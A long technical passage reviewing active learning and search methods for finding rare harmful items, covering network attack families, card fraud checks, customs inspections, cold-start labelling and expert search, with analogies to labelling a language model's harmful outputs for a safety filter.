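Beaugnon and colleagues ran all four methods on two public data sets, after removing malicious items until they made up 10% of each. That left 10,000 PDF files in Contagio and 74,826 connections in NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of KDD-Cup-99. Each run started with 20 labels from the most common families and ended after 1,000 labels on Contagio or 2,000 on NSL-KDD. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious item above a random benign one.

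| Method | Families found | Detection | Waiting time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Missed many | Ahead of ILAB early on NSL-KDD, behind it later | Similar to ILAB |
| Görnitz and colleagues | Missed many | Strong start on NSL-KDD; got worse with more labels on Contagio | Over 10 minutes on NSL-KDD |
| Aladin | Almost all, slightly more than ILAB | Got worse at first on Contagio; below ILAB on both sets | Rose sharply as it found more families |
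| ILAB | Almost all | Best overall on both sets | Under 1 minute on NSL-KDD |

ILAB was slightly worse than Aladin at finding families because it uses part of its labelling budget on typical items. Beaugnon and colleagues credit those items for ILAB's steadier detection. On Contagio, uncertainty sampling and Aladin filled the early training set with unusual files, and their detectors got worse before they improved.

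Waiting time matters because experts are expensive and sit idle until the next batch is ready. Beaugnon (2018) argues in *Expert-in-the-Loop Supervised Learning for Computer Security Detection Systems* that security experts would rather reduce their total labelling time than the number of labels. In the original Aladin project, experts labelled 1,000 items a day and the system computed the next batch overnight, so each batch drew on day-old feedback. ILAB is faster because it searches the two sides separately, and the expert can label the uncertain items while ILAB prepares the rest.

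### What the benchmarks leave out

The families in this comparison were partly artificial. Contagio has no family labels, so Beaugnon and colleagues created all 46 of its families with k-means, an algorithm that divides data into compact clusters. They did the same for the 15 benign families in NSL-KDD, but its 19 malicious families came from real attack names. ILAB and Aladin both model each family as a compact cluster, which may have given them an advantage over methods that don't.

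The harmful items were also much easier to find than they would be in practice. The 1,000 labels on Contagio covered 11% of the pool, and the average malicious family had about 56 members. Labelling 1,000 files at random would have found about six members of a family that size, but the comparison did not include random sampling. At a base rate of 1 in 5,000, the pool would have contained about two malicious files instead of 900. The simulated expert also gave the correct label and family every time.

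The poor result for the method of Görnitz and colleagues deserves less weight than the others. No public code existed, so Beaugnon and colleagues wrote their own version and had to guess several settings. They also say the rule favours items with few malicious neighbours, but the published formula favours items with few neighbours labelled normal. It gives its best score to items surrounded by known attacks. If the code followed the description, they tested a different rule. The failure on Contagio has a simpler explanation, though, which is that the benign files did not fit inside a sphere.

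Beaugnon and colleagues acknowledge that neither data set represents real traffic, but argue that this matters less for comparing labelling methods than for comparing detectors. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the base rate and the shape of the families affect which labelling method does best.

Detection scores also depend on how researchers split the data. In *Jasmine*, Klein, Bhulai and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on all the NSL-KDD training labels and tested it on the official test set, which includes attack types absent from the training set. It scored an F1 of 0.76, barely better than the 0.73 for flagging every connection. When they combined the two sets and split them at random, F1 rose to 0.99. Beaugnon and colleagues used random splits, so their detection scores measure performance on the same mix of attack families as the pool, not on new families.

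### Four experts and one day of traffic

Beaugnon and colleagues also tried ILAB on a day of real traffic from a working network. The pool was 463,913 external IP addresses, each described by 134 measurements, such as the number of ports it contacted. The initial labelled set contained 70 obvious scans caught by an existing detector and 70 normal addresses. A scan is an attempt to find open services on a network, often before an attack.

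With 1,000 labels, and never waiting more than 40 seconds between rounds, the expert found several attack families that were absent from the starting set. They included slow scans that make a single contact with a single address, scans hidden alongside an ordinary connection from the same source, and floods of connection requests meant to exhaust the network's resources. These results show that the method can move beyond the family it starts with, at least when the new families show up in the measurements. How many families the search missed is unknown, because nobody had a full list. The search could not find attacks inside established web or email connections, because the data recorded only traffic patterns, not content.

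A follow-up gave the same pool to four security experts who had never used the system. Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach, in *End-to-End Active Learning for Computer Security Experts* (2018), report these results:

| Expert | Labels | Time | Families created | Families after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 h 28 min | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 1 h 29 min | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 200 | 1 h 36 min | 29 | 26 |
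| 4 | 200 | 1 h 57 min | 22 | 17 |

At these speeds, 1,000 labels would take five to ten hours. The experts disagreed about what counts as a family and whether misconfigured machines were anomalous or just a common part of network traffic. Beaugnon and colleagues therefore had no agreed set of correct answers for scoring the four detectors. The experts checked the alerts on the next day's traffic themselves and said their detectors caught everything the existing detector did, plus some stealthier scans.

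The first two experts did not know which measurements the detector used, and both created families that it could not distinguish. One later merged them, but the other kept them separate and ended up with a worse detector. The remaining two knew the measurements and avoided this problem. A team labelling model outputs should tell its experts what input the detector receives, for instance whether it gets the whole conversation or only the last reply.

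### Changing the mix as the labels come in

ILAB and Aladin both fix the split between uncertain and atypical items in advance. Jasmine, the method proposed by Klein and colleagues, adjusts it after every round. It selects uncertain, anomalous and random items. The random share shrinks on a fixed schedule, and the split between the other two depends on how wrong the classifier was about the last batch. In its simplest form, the score for each type is

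δ = (1/Q) Σ |ŷ − y|,

where the sum covers only the items the classifier got wrong, Q is the number of items of that type, ŷ is the predicted probability of an attack, and y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. The type with the higher score gets a larger share of the next batch. A confident mistake adds more than a hesitant one, which should help with a family like M1.

But the formula also favours uncertain items. The classifier gives them probabilities near 0.5, so it gets roughly half of them wrong, and each mistake adds about 0.5. Their score is therefore about 0.25 even when they reveal nothing surprising. If the classifier predicts anomalous items with 90% confidence, more than 28% of those predictions have to be wrong before the share of anomalous items increases. Klein and colleagues saw this tendency on the official NSL-KDD test set, where choosing only anomalies worked best at first,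 but Jasmine did not shift towards them.

Klein and colleagues compared the methods in six tests, using three versions of the data and two sizes of starting set for each. In the long run Jasmine beat Aladin in all six, partly because it used a stronger classifier. A fairer comparison is with a fixed half-and-half split using the same classifier. At about 1,000 labels, the fixed split was significantly better in four of the six tests and Jasmine in none. Jasmine overtook the fixed split on the official NSL-KDD test only after 5,000 to 10,000 labels. On this evidence, a team with 1,000 labels has little reason to use an adaptive mix. However, Klein and colleagues recorded only whether each item was an attack, so they could not count missed families.

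### When known families move

A detector can also become confidently wrong about attack families it once recognized, because attacks and normal traffic both change over time (drift). Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a detector on traffic from a small test network in 2017 and applied it to a larger one in 2018. F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.61, although the types of attack were mostly the same. They then tried several ways of choosing about 800 items of the 2018 traffic to label, including uncertainty sampling and their own method, which fits one density model to the old labelled data and another to the new data, then picks items that are common in the new data but unusual in the old.

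| Attack class | Share of 2018 sample | Uncertainty sampling | Density comparison | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenEye (denial of service) | 6.9% | 578 | 30 | 55 |
| Bot | 9.7% | 0 | 19 | 77 |
| Password guessing over FTP | 9.3% | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| Slow HTTP (denial of service) | 9.0% | 0 | 53 | 72 |
| Infiltration | 9.1% | 21 | 153 | 73 |
| Web attack | 0.15% | 36 | 26 | 1 |

Uncertainty sampling used nearly three quarters of its labels on one class and none on three others that together made up 28% of the sample. These three classes were not rare and all appeared in the old training data, so the most likely explanation, which Gupta and colleagues give, is that the detector misclassified them with high confidence. Yet uncertainty sampling found more web attacks, by far the rarest class, than the density comparison did. It can therefore miss a common attack family entirely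 if that family lies far from the decision boundary, even when it works well on a rare one close to it.

After retraining, F1 was 0.74 with uncertainty sampling and 0.82 with the density comparison, compared with 0.93 for training on all the 2018 labels. Using a generative model to add artificial examples of the rarer attack classes raised the density comparison's F1 to 0.86. However, attacks made up about three quarters of the 2018 sample, and earlier research had found labelling errors in both years' data.

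Gupta and colleagues also used traffic from a Spanish internet provider, training on July and testing on August. A neural network scored 0.68 with uncertainty sampling and 0.71 with the density comparison, hardly different from its 0.69 with no new labels. A classifier built from decision trees scored 0.90 and 0.91 with the same two methods. The choice of classifier mattered far more there than the choice of labels. Artificial examples raised the neural network's score to 0.90, but a generator needs real examples to imitate, so it can't supply examples of an attack family that labelling has missed.

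Some methods save expert time by using the model's own labels for items it classifies with high confidence. *ADAPT* (2025) does this for Android malware, which also drifts, and one version adds 50 expert labels a month on the most uncertain apps. Self-labelling could make a hidden family harder to find. In the example on the line, the detector classifies M1 as benign with high confidence, so M1 could be added to the training set as harmless traffic while the experts label items near the cut-off.

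## How a card processor spends 100 fraud checks a day

Companies that screen card payments have little room for exploration, because every check that produces a label is also a chance to stop a theft. When software flags a card, an investigator phones the cardholder and asks about recent purchases. The company blocks the card if any were fraudulent, and the answers become training labels for the next day's model. A call about a genuine purchase also produces a label but stops no fraud. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, warn that investigators may ignore alerts after too many false alarms, and that they would ignore requests to check purchases chosen only to inform the model.

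Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested whether exploration is worth its cost under these conditions. They replayed 12 million real transactions from the payment company Worldline, covering 60 days at about 200,000 a day. About 0.2% of the transactions were fraudulent, and the simulated investigators could check 100 cards a day. Each day worked like this:

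1. Train a classifier on all the labels so far.
2. Score the day's new transactions.
3. Select the 100 − q transactions with the highest scores.
4. Select q more for exploration.
5. Have the investigators check all 100.
6. Label m of the unchecked transactions as genuine, without asking anyone.
7. Add all these labels to the training set, and return to step 1 the next day.

The baseline was highest-risk querying, which sets both q and m to zero. The tests of exploration used q = 5, and the tests of assumed labels used m = 1,000. Carcillo and colleagues chose these values by trial and error, within the limits of what Worldline could ask of its investigators. They ran each method 20 times and compared them mainly by precision among the 100 highest-scoring transactions.

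### Why a score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance

The scores of 2.4 million cards over 15 days show where the fraud was:

| Score | Fraudulent cards | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.13% | 1 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.35% | about 3 |
| Above 0.95 | 23.3% | about 180 |
| Above 0.99 | 61.9% | about 480 |

Checking 100 cards a day with scores above 0.99 would find about 62 frauds a day. Checking 100 a day with scores near 0.5, the ones uncertainty sampling selects, would find one fraud every three days.

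The scores are misleading because the classifier learned from a balanced training set, with as many frauds as genuine transactions. If it is otherwise accurate, a card with score s has true odds of fraud of

s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p),

where p is the base rate. At s = 0.5 the first factor is 1, so the chance of fraud is just the base rate, 0.13%. An even chance requires a score of about 0.9987. The cards that are hardest to call are therefore near the top of the ranking, where highest-risk querying already looks. Carcillo and colleagues mention that a higher threshold might suit fraud detection, but their version of uncertainty sampling used 0.5. Its poor result says little about a version that used the true probabilities.

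A classifier trained on unbalanced data can instead score rare cases too low, even when it ranks them well. In *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (2021), Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues trained a network with one example of each of 25 rare road signs, then labelled the 50 images that scored highest for each sign. For one sign, every score was below 0.1, yet 16 of the 20 highest-scoring images showed that sign. The first round found an average of 22 new examples per sign, compared with fewer than five for random sampling or a form of uncertainty sampling. After three rounds, F1 on the rare signs rose from 0.17 to 0.72. Highest-risk querying produced the better classifier here, unlike in Lewis and Gale's test on headlines, probably because a network with one example of a sign benefits most from seeing more. Road signs are also designed to be easy to tell apart, as Jaghouar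 and colleagues point out.

### Five exploratory checks a day

In the card simulation, exploration did not improve on checking only the highest-risk transactions. Precision was significantly lower when the five exploratory checks went to random transactions or to the most unusual-looking ones, and choosing uncertain transactions brought no gain. Outlier detectors that used no labels did very badly.

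The low base rate can easily explain these results. Five checks a day for 60 days is 300 checks. On average, 300 random checks would find less than one fraud, and 300 checks near a score of 0.5 would find about one. These checks replaced others near the top of the ranking. If only one in ten of those would have found a fraud, the company missed 30 frauds. Carcillo and colleagues also attribute the results to the low base rate and the small exploration budget. Their experiment shows that five checks a day are too few to discover much, but it doesn't rule out that there was more to discover.

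Adjusting the mix according to results would not solve this. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) proposes giving each selection strategy an equal chance of being used at first, then changing those chances according to the rewards each one earns. A strategy that finds one fraud in 60 days would soon rarely be used, even if that fraud could have led to many others. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) recommends looking for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than from a real overlap between fraud and normal spending. That would at least direct exploration towards unfamiliar purchases.

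### Labelling unchecked transactions as genuine

The best method spent all 100 checks on the highest-ranked transactions and each day added 1,000 random unchecked transactions to the training set, assuming they were all genuine. This raised precision by 5.84%. Combining it with five checks on uncertain transactions raised precision by 5.15%, so exploration again added nothing. In a second test, which counted fraudulent cards instead of transactions and used a more complex classifier, the gain from assumed labels was 3.21%.

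Few of these assumed labels are wrong. At a base rate of 0.2%, 1,000 random transactions include about two frauds, so assuming they are all legitimate labels about 998 correctly. Investigators would need ten days to check that many. The classifier also learns from these labels what ordinary spending looks like. Under highest-risk querying, every new label comes from a purchase that already looked suspicious, so the training set becomes less like the transactions the classifier has to score.

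Two further tests support this explanation. Copying genuine transactions already in the training set, or creating artificial ones between them, did not improve precision, so the benefit came from new examples rather than from a larger training set. Removing some or all of the genuine transactions that investigators had checked made the results worse, because the classifier needed both ordinary purchases and suspicious ones that turned out to be harmless. Assuming labels for 2% of the day's transactions, or about 4,000, worked best. Precision fell beyond that, which Carcillo and colleagues attribute to too many genuine examples in the training set.

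The two wrong labels a day do little damage if they belong to a familiar type of fraud, because the investigators supply many correct labels for that type. They matter more for a type that the investigators never check, because it has no other labels. In the earlier example of a million model outputs, 400 were in a language that the filter did not cover, and 20 of those contained dangerous medical advice. A team that labelled 60,000 random outputs as harmless would include about 24 in that language, one of them dangerous. The model would learn from all 24 that outputs in this language are safe.

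Cardholders eventually dispute many of the frauds that investigators miss, which lets the card company correct those labels. But a person who asked a language model for a poison recipe and got one is unlikely to report it. Labeling unchecked cases as harmless is also much riskier when harm is common. At a base rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 such labels would be wrong.

### When active search favours exploration

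Highest-risk querying is the simplest strategy for active search, the problem of finding as many positive items as possible with a fixed number of labels. Garnett and colleagues prove that it is the best rule for the last label, when the result can't guide any further choices. Earlier in the search, a rule that looks further ahead can outperform it by an arbitrarily large factor. Their proof uses large groups of items that share a label and small groups that are slightly more likely to be positive. Highest-risk querying keeps choosing the small groups, even though finding one positive in a large group would identify enough others to fill the rest of the budget.

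Calculating the best choice exactly means considering every possible sequence of later choices and answers, which is impractical for more than a few steps. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, use a shortcut. They imagine that, after the next answer, the team will spend all its remaining labels at once on the items that then look most likely to be positive. If r labels remain after this one, the score of item x is

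P(x is positive) + E[sum of the r highest probabilities after labelling x].

The expectation E averages over the two possible answers. The first term rewards an immediate find, and the second rewards information that leads to later finds. As r falls, the second term matters less, and for the last label the rule is the same as highest-risk querying. On drug and materials data, this rule generally found more targets than short-sighted rules did.

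A simple case shows when exploration wins. Suppose there are plenty of unrelated items with chance a of being positive. An exploratory item has a lower chance b, but if it is positive, it reveals a group of at least r similar items, each with chance c. Choosing a familiar item scores a + ra. Choosing the exploratory one scores b + r(bc + (1 − b)a). The exploratory item is better when

r > (a − b) / (b(c − a)).

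Suppose a is 37%, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent under one of the methods that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested. Suppose also that a discovery makes later checks 90% precise. With random exploration, b is 0.13%, so a discovery would have to lead to more than 535 further checks for the same kind of fraud for exploration to be worthwhile. Near a score of 0.5, b is 0.35% and the threshold falls to about 200. A group of 535 cards would be about 4% of all the fraudulent cards in 60 days, so a group that large could exist. But the formula assumes that every fraud found by exploration belongs to such a group, and that highest-risk querying would never reach the group.

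Exploration works better in the uncovered language, where b is 5%, compared with a = 15% for the outputs that the filter flags. If a find raised the chance for similar outputs to 50%, exploring would yield more finds overall as long as each find led to at least six more labels on those outputs. Exploration can therefore be worthwhile where the current model is known to have no coverage, even when random exploration would waste the budget.

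The card processor also has to choose all 100 cards before it gets any answers, so finding fraud in the morning can't change which cards it checks in the afternoon. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in the worst cases, choosing one item at a time finds more than choosing in batches of size b, by a factor that grows at least as fast as b / log T, where T is the total budget. One remedy is to build the batch one item at a time, assuming after each choice that the item was negative and updating the other probabilities. This lowers the probabilities of near-copies, so the batch becomes more varied. Combined with highest-risk querying, this method gives close to the best possible chance of finding at least one fraud.

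All these rules depend on the model's probabilities, which can stay wrong under highest-risk querying. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated insurance claims with two features, each between 0 and 1, that both raised the chance of fraud. Highest-risk querying always chose a claim with both features at 1, so the model could learn their combined effect but not how much each one contributed. After 1,000 investigations, its estimates had settled on wrong values. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk, led to the right values.

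However, every claim in that simulation had at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent. When fraud is rare, selecting transactions in proportion to their risk scores works only if the scores are true probabilities. A classifier trained on balanced data might give 200,000 ordinary transactions an average score of 0.05. Their scores would total 10,000, compared with about 100 for the top 100 transactions, so nearly all the checks would go to random ordinary transactions.

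### Late labels and changing fraud

Labels from investigators arrive within a day, but most others arrive late. Companies treat a purchase as genuine if the cardholder has not disputed it within a set time, often several weeks. By then, both fraud and normal spending may have changed. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied this delay using 54.8 million transactions over about ten months, assuming 100 checked cards a day and a one-week wait for all other labels. They trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaged the two models' scores.

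| Labels used for training | Checked cards that were fraudulent | AUC over all transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' and delayed, in separate models | 37% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' only | 32% | 0.87 |
| All labels from the past week, with no delay | 30% | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and delayed, in one model | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed only | 25% | 0.94 |

The third row is impossible in practice because it requires the correct label for every transaction the next day. A model trained only on the investigators' labels still chose better cards to check than the one in the third row, though it was the worst at ranking all transactions. Its sampling bias helped because the investigators had labeled the same kind of suspicious purchases that the model had to rank. When a single model was trained on both the investigators' labels and the delayed labels, the delayed labels greatly outnumbered the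 others and this advantage disappeared.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct the bias by giving less weight to transactions that were more likely to be selected for checking, a standard way to make a biased training set resemble the whole pool. With the weights, only 26% of the checked cards were fraudulent, down from 32%. The weights reduced the influence of the riskiest transactions, which were the most useful ones, but the weighted model also used a different type of classifier, which may explain part of the drop.

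Fraud changed slowly in these data. With a 15-day delay, a model trained only once found fraud on 23% of the cards it selected over the ten months, compared with 24% for one retrained daily on delayed labels. In an earlier data set covering four and a half months, the figures were 20% and 24%. A 60-day test may therefore include too little change for exploration to prove useful.

### What several years of customs records show

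A longer test needs correct labels for items that the system would not have chosen. Card records lack some of these because they count unnoticed frauds as genuine payments, so an exploratory check that found one would be scored as a false alarm. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, had better records from three African countries that had inspected nearly all their imports. They simulated a system that retrained every week and, after a short starting period, inspected only 10% of imports. One version inspected only the highest-risk items, while the other used a tenth of its inspections on random items.

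| Country | Imports with fraud | Length of records | Highest-risk only | With 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 4 years | 60% | 62% |
| N | 4.1% | 5 years | 83% | 84% |
| T | 8.2% | 5 years | 16% | 57% |

The last two columns give the extra tax recovered as a share of the most that any choice of inspections could have recovered, averaged over 13 weeks. Exploration raised this share in all three countries, but only slightly in two of them. In country T, highest-risk querying got stuck on a small group of importers. It inspected goods 410,949 times from only 1,392 importers and found fraud in about 12% of those inspections, little more than random inspections would have. The version with exploration found fraud in about 28% of its inspections.

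One importer in country T declared 59 shipments over two and a half years without being inspected, and eight of them were fraudulent. After an exploratory inspection found a fraud, the retrained model detected later ones by itself. Trade patterns also shifted, and a new country became the main source of one group of products within two years. More sophisticated exploration recovered only about one percentage point more than random inspections. The best share of inspections to use for exploration was 1% in country M and 30% in country T, and Kim and colleagues could not calculate it in advance.

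Exploration found fraud far more often here than in the card simulation. In country T, 41,100 exploratory inspections found about 2,400 frauds, while 300 random card checks would find less than one. In the earlier formula, a was about 12% and b about 6%. Of the items that only the exploring version judged high-risk, 36% were fraudulent. With c at 36%, a find needed to lead to only five more inspections to justify the exploration.

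Kim and colleagues also ran the comparison on artificial data covering one year. Highest-risk querying recovered 30% of the possible revenue, and every version with exploration recovered about 29%. Sixty days of card data could easily be too short to show a benefit that takes years to appear. But more time alone would not make random exploration work when only 1 in 5,000 outputs is harmful. At that rate, labeling 100 random outputs, a tenth of a 1,000-label budget, would find a harmful one about once in 50 attempts.

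## Starting a fraud detector with no labelled fraud

A company that installs a new fraud detector may have no labelled fraud, and cardholders' complaints take weeks to arrive. Uncertainty sampling and highest-risk querying both rank purchases by a classifier's scores. A classifier trained only on genuine purchases can't learn to distinguish them from fraud, so neither method can choose better than chance until someone finds a fraud.

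When fraud is rare, the label budget may run out before investigators find any. If 1 purchase in 10,000 is fraudulent and investigators check 2,000 random purchases a day, they will need five days on average to find one fraud.

### From random checks to a trained classifier

Barata, Leite and colleagues (2021), in *Active learning for imbalanced data under cold start*, propose a sequence of selection rules for this period:

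1. Wait one day for unlabelled purchases to accumulate, then label a random batch of 100.
2. Fit an outlier detector to the labelled purchases only. Use it to score the unlabelled ones, and label the 100 that look least like anything labelled so far.
3. Repeat step 2 until the labelled set contains at least one fraud and one genuine purchase.
4. Train a classifier on all the labels, label the 100 purchases with scores closest to 0.5, and repeat.

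They call step 2 Outlier Discriminative Active Learning (ODAL). Their outlier detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to items that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.

An ordinary outlier detector fitted to the whole pool could keep returning the same kind of odd but genuine purchase, because labelling some of them does not make the others less unusual. Once investigators have labelled a batch of these purchases, ODAL no longer treats similar ones as new and selects other kinds of purchases instead.

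Discriminative active learning, the exploration method that worked well on hate speech, compares the labelled set with the unlabelled pool instead. Its score for item x is

1 / (1 + c · L(x)/U(x)),

where L(x) and U(x) are the densities of labelled and unlabelled items around x, and c is the number of labelled items divided by the number of unlabelled ones. The score is high when L(x) is small compared with U(x), so the method favours crowded parts of the pool.

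Suppose supermarket purchases make up 10% of the pool but only 2% of the labelled set, a ratio of 0.2. An unusual kind of purchase, spread over a region of the same size, makes up 0.02% of the pool and an estimated 0.01% of the labelled set, a ratio of 0.5. Discriminative active learning would choose more supermarket purchases because their ratio is lower. ODAL ignores how common each kind is in the pool and would choose the unusual kind, because the labelled set contains almost nothing like it. Rare fraud is more likely to lie in a sparse part of the pool than in a crowded one. ODAL is also much faster, since it trains on hundreds or thousands of labelled items instead of the whole pool.

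### Results on four sets of card payments

Barata and colleagues replayed real card transactions from four businesses. They kept only a sample of the cards in three of the datasets, but preserved the fraud rate and each sampled card's full history.

| Data set | Fraud rate, roughly | Labels a day | Labelling period | Frauds expected in the first batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 2 weeks | 0.01 |
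| Bank 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 week | 0.1 |
| Payment processor | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 week | 1 |
| Online merchant | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 week | 1 |

The researchers tested 12 ways of choosing which payments to label. They ran each one 35 times in each of five time periods, with different random choices each time. After labelling ended, they tested each classifier on the next four weeks of payments. They compared the results with a more carefully tuned classifier trained on every label from the four weeks before the test, and with a method that labelled every payment that arrived during the labelling period.

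The best sequences improved on random sampling by up to 80%, using 2% to 10% as many labels as the tuned classifier. On Bank 1 they matched labelling every purchase in three of the five periods and did much worse in the other two. Across all four data sets, labelling everything ranked first, and the sequence of random sampling, ODAL and uncertainty sampling was close behind. The ranking took into account how quickly each method improved as well as how good its final classifier was.

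Adding ODAL helped most where fraud was rarest, mainly by guarding against very long searches for the first fraud. Without it, investigators label random purchases until they find a fraud, which on Bank 1 takes about 10,000 labels on average and far more in an unlucky run. Barata and colleagues therefore looked at the 10th percentile of frauds found, the number that nine runs in ten exceed. Early in the labelling on Bank 1, ODAL raised this number by about three times the average number of frauds found without it. The benefit almost disappeared on the merchant's data, where the first random batch has a 63% chance of containing a fraud.

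Uncertainty sampling did well here, although choosing purchases with scores near 0.5 had found almost no fraud in the earlier card simulation. That was probably because the earlier classifier's balanced training set had inflated its scores. With one fraud among several hundred labels, a classifier like the one that Barata and colleagues used would score most purchases well below 0.5. The purchases nearest to 0.5 would then be the highest-scoring ones, so uncertainty sampling would at first choose nearly the same purchases as highest-risk querying.

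Another version does not depend on the scores being true probabilities. If 1 purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent, it labels the purchases ranked near the top 0.1% mark, where a perfect classifier would put its cut-off. This version did very badly on some data sets. It also requires an estimate of the fraud rate, which a team in a cold start doesn't have.

Even with the best sequences, performance often levelled off only after 3,000 to 6,000 labels where fraud was more common, and after more than 20,000 on data as unbalanced as Bank 1's. A team with 1,000 labels would get through ten batches, or half a day's work at Bank 1's rate.

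All the authors worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and nobody outside the company can check the results on its clients' private data. The simulated investigators made no mistakes, because the program revealed the label already on record. In a real cold start, an investigator who wrongly cleared the first fraud would prolong the search, and one who wrongly reported a fraud would end it too early. Barata and colleagues say the method still needs a test with live analysts.

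### When the harmful items look ordinary

ODAL helps only if fraud looks different from the purchases already labelled. *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (Lorenz, Silva and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study from the same company, tested seven outlier detectors on Bitcoin transactions and found that the illicit ones did not stand out. When each detector flagged 5% of the transactions, the best had an F1 of 0.11 and the isolation forest scored 0.00, compared with 0.82 for a classifier trained on all the labels. The illicit transactions were mixed in with the legitimate ones, possibly because criminals had copied normal behaviour.

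Lorenz and colleagues then tested several ways of choosing labels, starting each time with a random batch of 50. Like ODAL, their isolation forest looked for items unlike the labelled set. These are the average F1 scores with their best type of classifier, which scored 0.83 when trained on all of the roughly 30,000 labels:

| Rule after the first batch | 200 labels | 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling throughout | 0.74 | 0.80 |
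| Isolation forest throughout | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Random sampling, then uncertainty sampling | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Isolation forest, then uncertainty sampling | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The last row is only weak evidence for starting with an isolation forest, because about 10% of the labelled transactions were illicit. A random batch of 50 therefore had a 99.5% chance of containing at least one illicit transaction, and the program would have switched to uncertainty sampling almost immediately. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, and there the isolation forest did worse than random sampling. When Lorenz and colleagues reduced the illicit share to 2% and then to 0.5%, random sampling followed by uncertainty sampling did best.

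A language model's harmful outputs could be just as hard to spot. An answer with a dangerous dose may differ by one digit from thousands of safe answers about the same drug. Once experts had labelled a few of the safe answers, ODAL would rank the dangerous one as familiar.

ODAL can also stop too soon. Finding one fraud of any kind triggers the switch to uncertainty sampling, which may then miss other kinds, as it did with attack families. Barata and colleagues didn't count frauds by type, so their results can't show how often this happened. A team that wants to find every kind of harm could still use ODAL to choose a few examples in each batch after finding the first harmful one.

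### Asking experts to search

Experts can also search for harmful examples themselves instead of judging examples that software has chosen. Attenberg and Provost studied this approach at AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers avoid web pages with objectionable content, in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009). They published the study the next year as *Why label when you can search?* (2010). Some of AdSafe's categories appeared on only 1 page in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, but a person with a search engine can often find hate speech quickly.

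They compared search with active learning on six collections of text in which between 1 in 20 and 1 in 200 items belonged to the target class. Search produced better classifiers from the same number of examples, usually by a wide margin. They then made the target class rarer in a test on web pages about science. At about 1 page in 10,000, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find even one example in 10,000 labels.

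Attenberg and Provost also varied the cost of search, since finding an example may take longer than judging one. On newsgroup articles, where about 1 in 80 belonged to the target class, search and uncertainty sampling gave equal value when finding an example cost about as much as eight labels. From their experience with online workers, they estimated the actual cost at about two labels per example for the first few hundred pages. A combined method searched first, then switched to uncertainty sampling once further searching brought little improvement. At the break-even cost, it did better than either method alone.

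But these experiments only simulated searching, by drawing equal numbers of target and other items at random from data that already had labels. Real searchers find the examples they can imagine and the ones their search engine ranks highly, so their finds would be less varied than a random draw. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this, and warn that keyword filters have the same bias more strongly. If a team also uses the filter to collect its test data, the test won't reveal what the filter misses.

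In a later experiment, *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid online workers up to 50 cents for each web page that an existing classifier got wrong, with larger rewards for more confident mistakes. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages sampled evenly across the classifier's range of scores. In a quarter of the errors they found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless. People can therefore find examples that uncertainty sampling would avoid. But the percentages don't account for the time workers spent looking, and the method can't provide the first examples because it needs a working classifier.

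Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers had to create a separate task for objectionable pages that the classifier had missed.

Expert search depends on people being able to describe the harm and on the pool being searchable. Hartford and colleagues point out that a search engine can't look for one particular meaning of a word. It can't look for advice that is wrong for a particular patient either. Search would miss harms nobody has thought of and harms in languages the experts don't read. A classifier's measured performance can also be misleading when its labels come from search. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* reports that text search gave a new classifier useful positive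 examples in simulations that started with no labels, but that this benefit has to be weighed against getting an unbiased estimate of performance. A team that searches for training examples should still label some randomly chosen examples for testing.

### Growing from five known examples

Sometimes a team already has a few harmful examples, perhaps from complaints or incident reports. Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rare Category Classifiers on a Tight Labeling Budget*, start with five images of a rare category and a large unlabelled pool:

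1. Average the embeddings of the five images, and rank the pool by similarity to that average.
2. Ask a person to label the ten highest-ranked images.
3. Label some images from the bottom half of the ranking as negative without asking anyone.
4. Train a simple classifier on all these labels, and use it to rank the pool again.
5. Ask for ten more labels. Choose the highest-scoring images while the person has labelled fewer positives than negatives, and the most uncertain images otherwise.
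6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. After every 50 labels from the person, retrain the neural network that produces the embeddings.

The number of automatic negatives in step 3 is 100 × (P + 0.1N), where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives known so far. If the first ten labels are two positives and eight negatives, and they bring P to 7 and N to 8, the program adds 780 automatic negatives. These serve the same purpose as the assumed genuine purchases in the card simulation, but they are less likely to be mislabelled because they come from the bottom half of the ranking.

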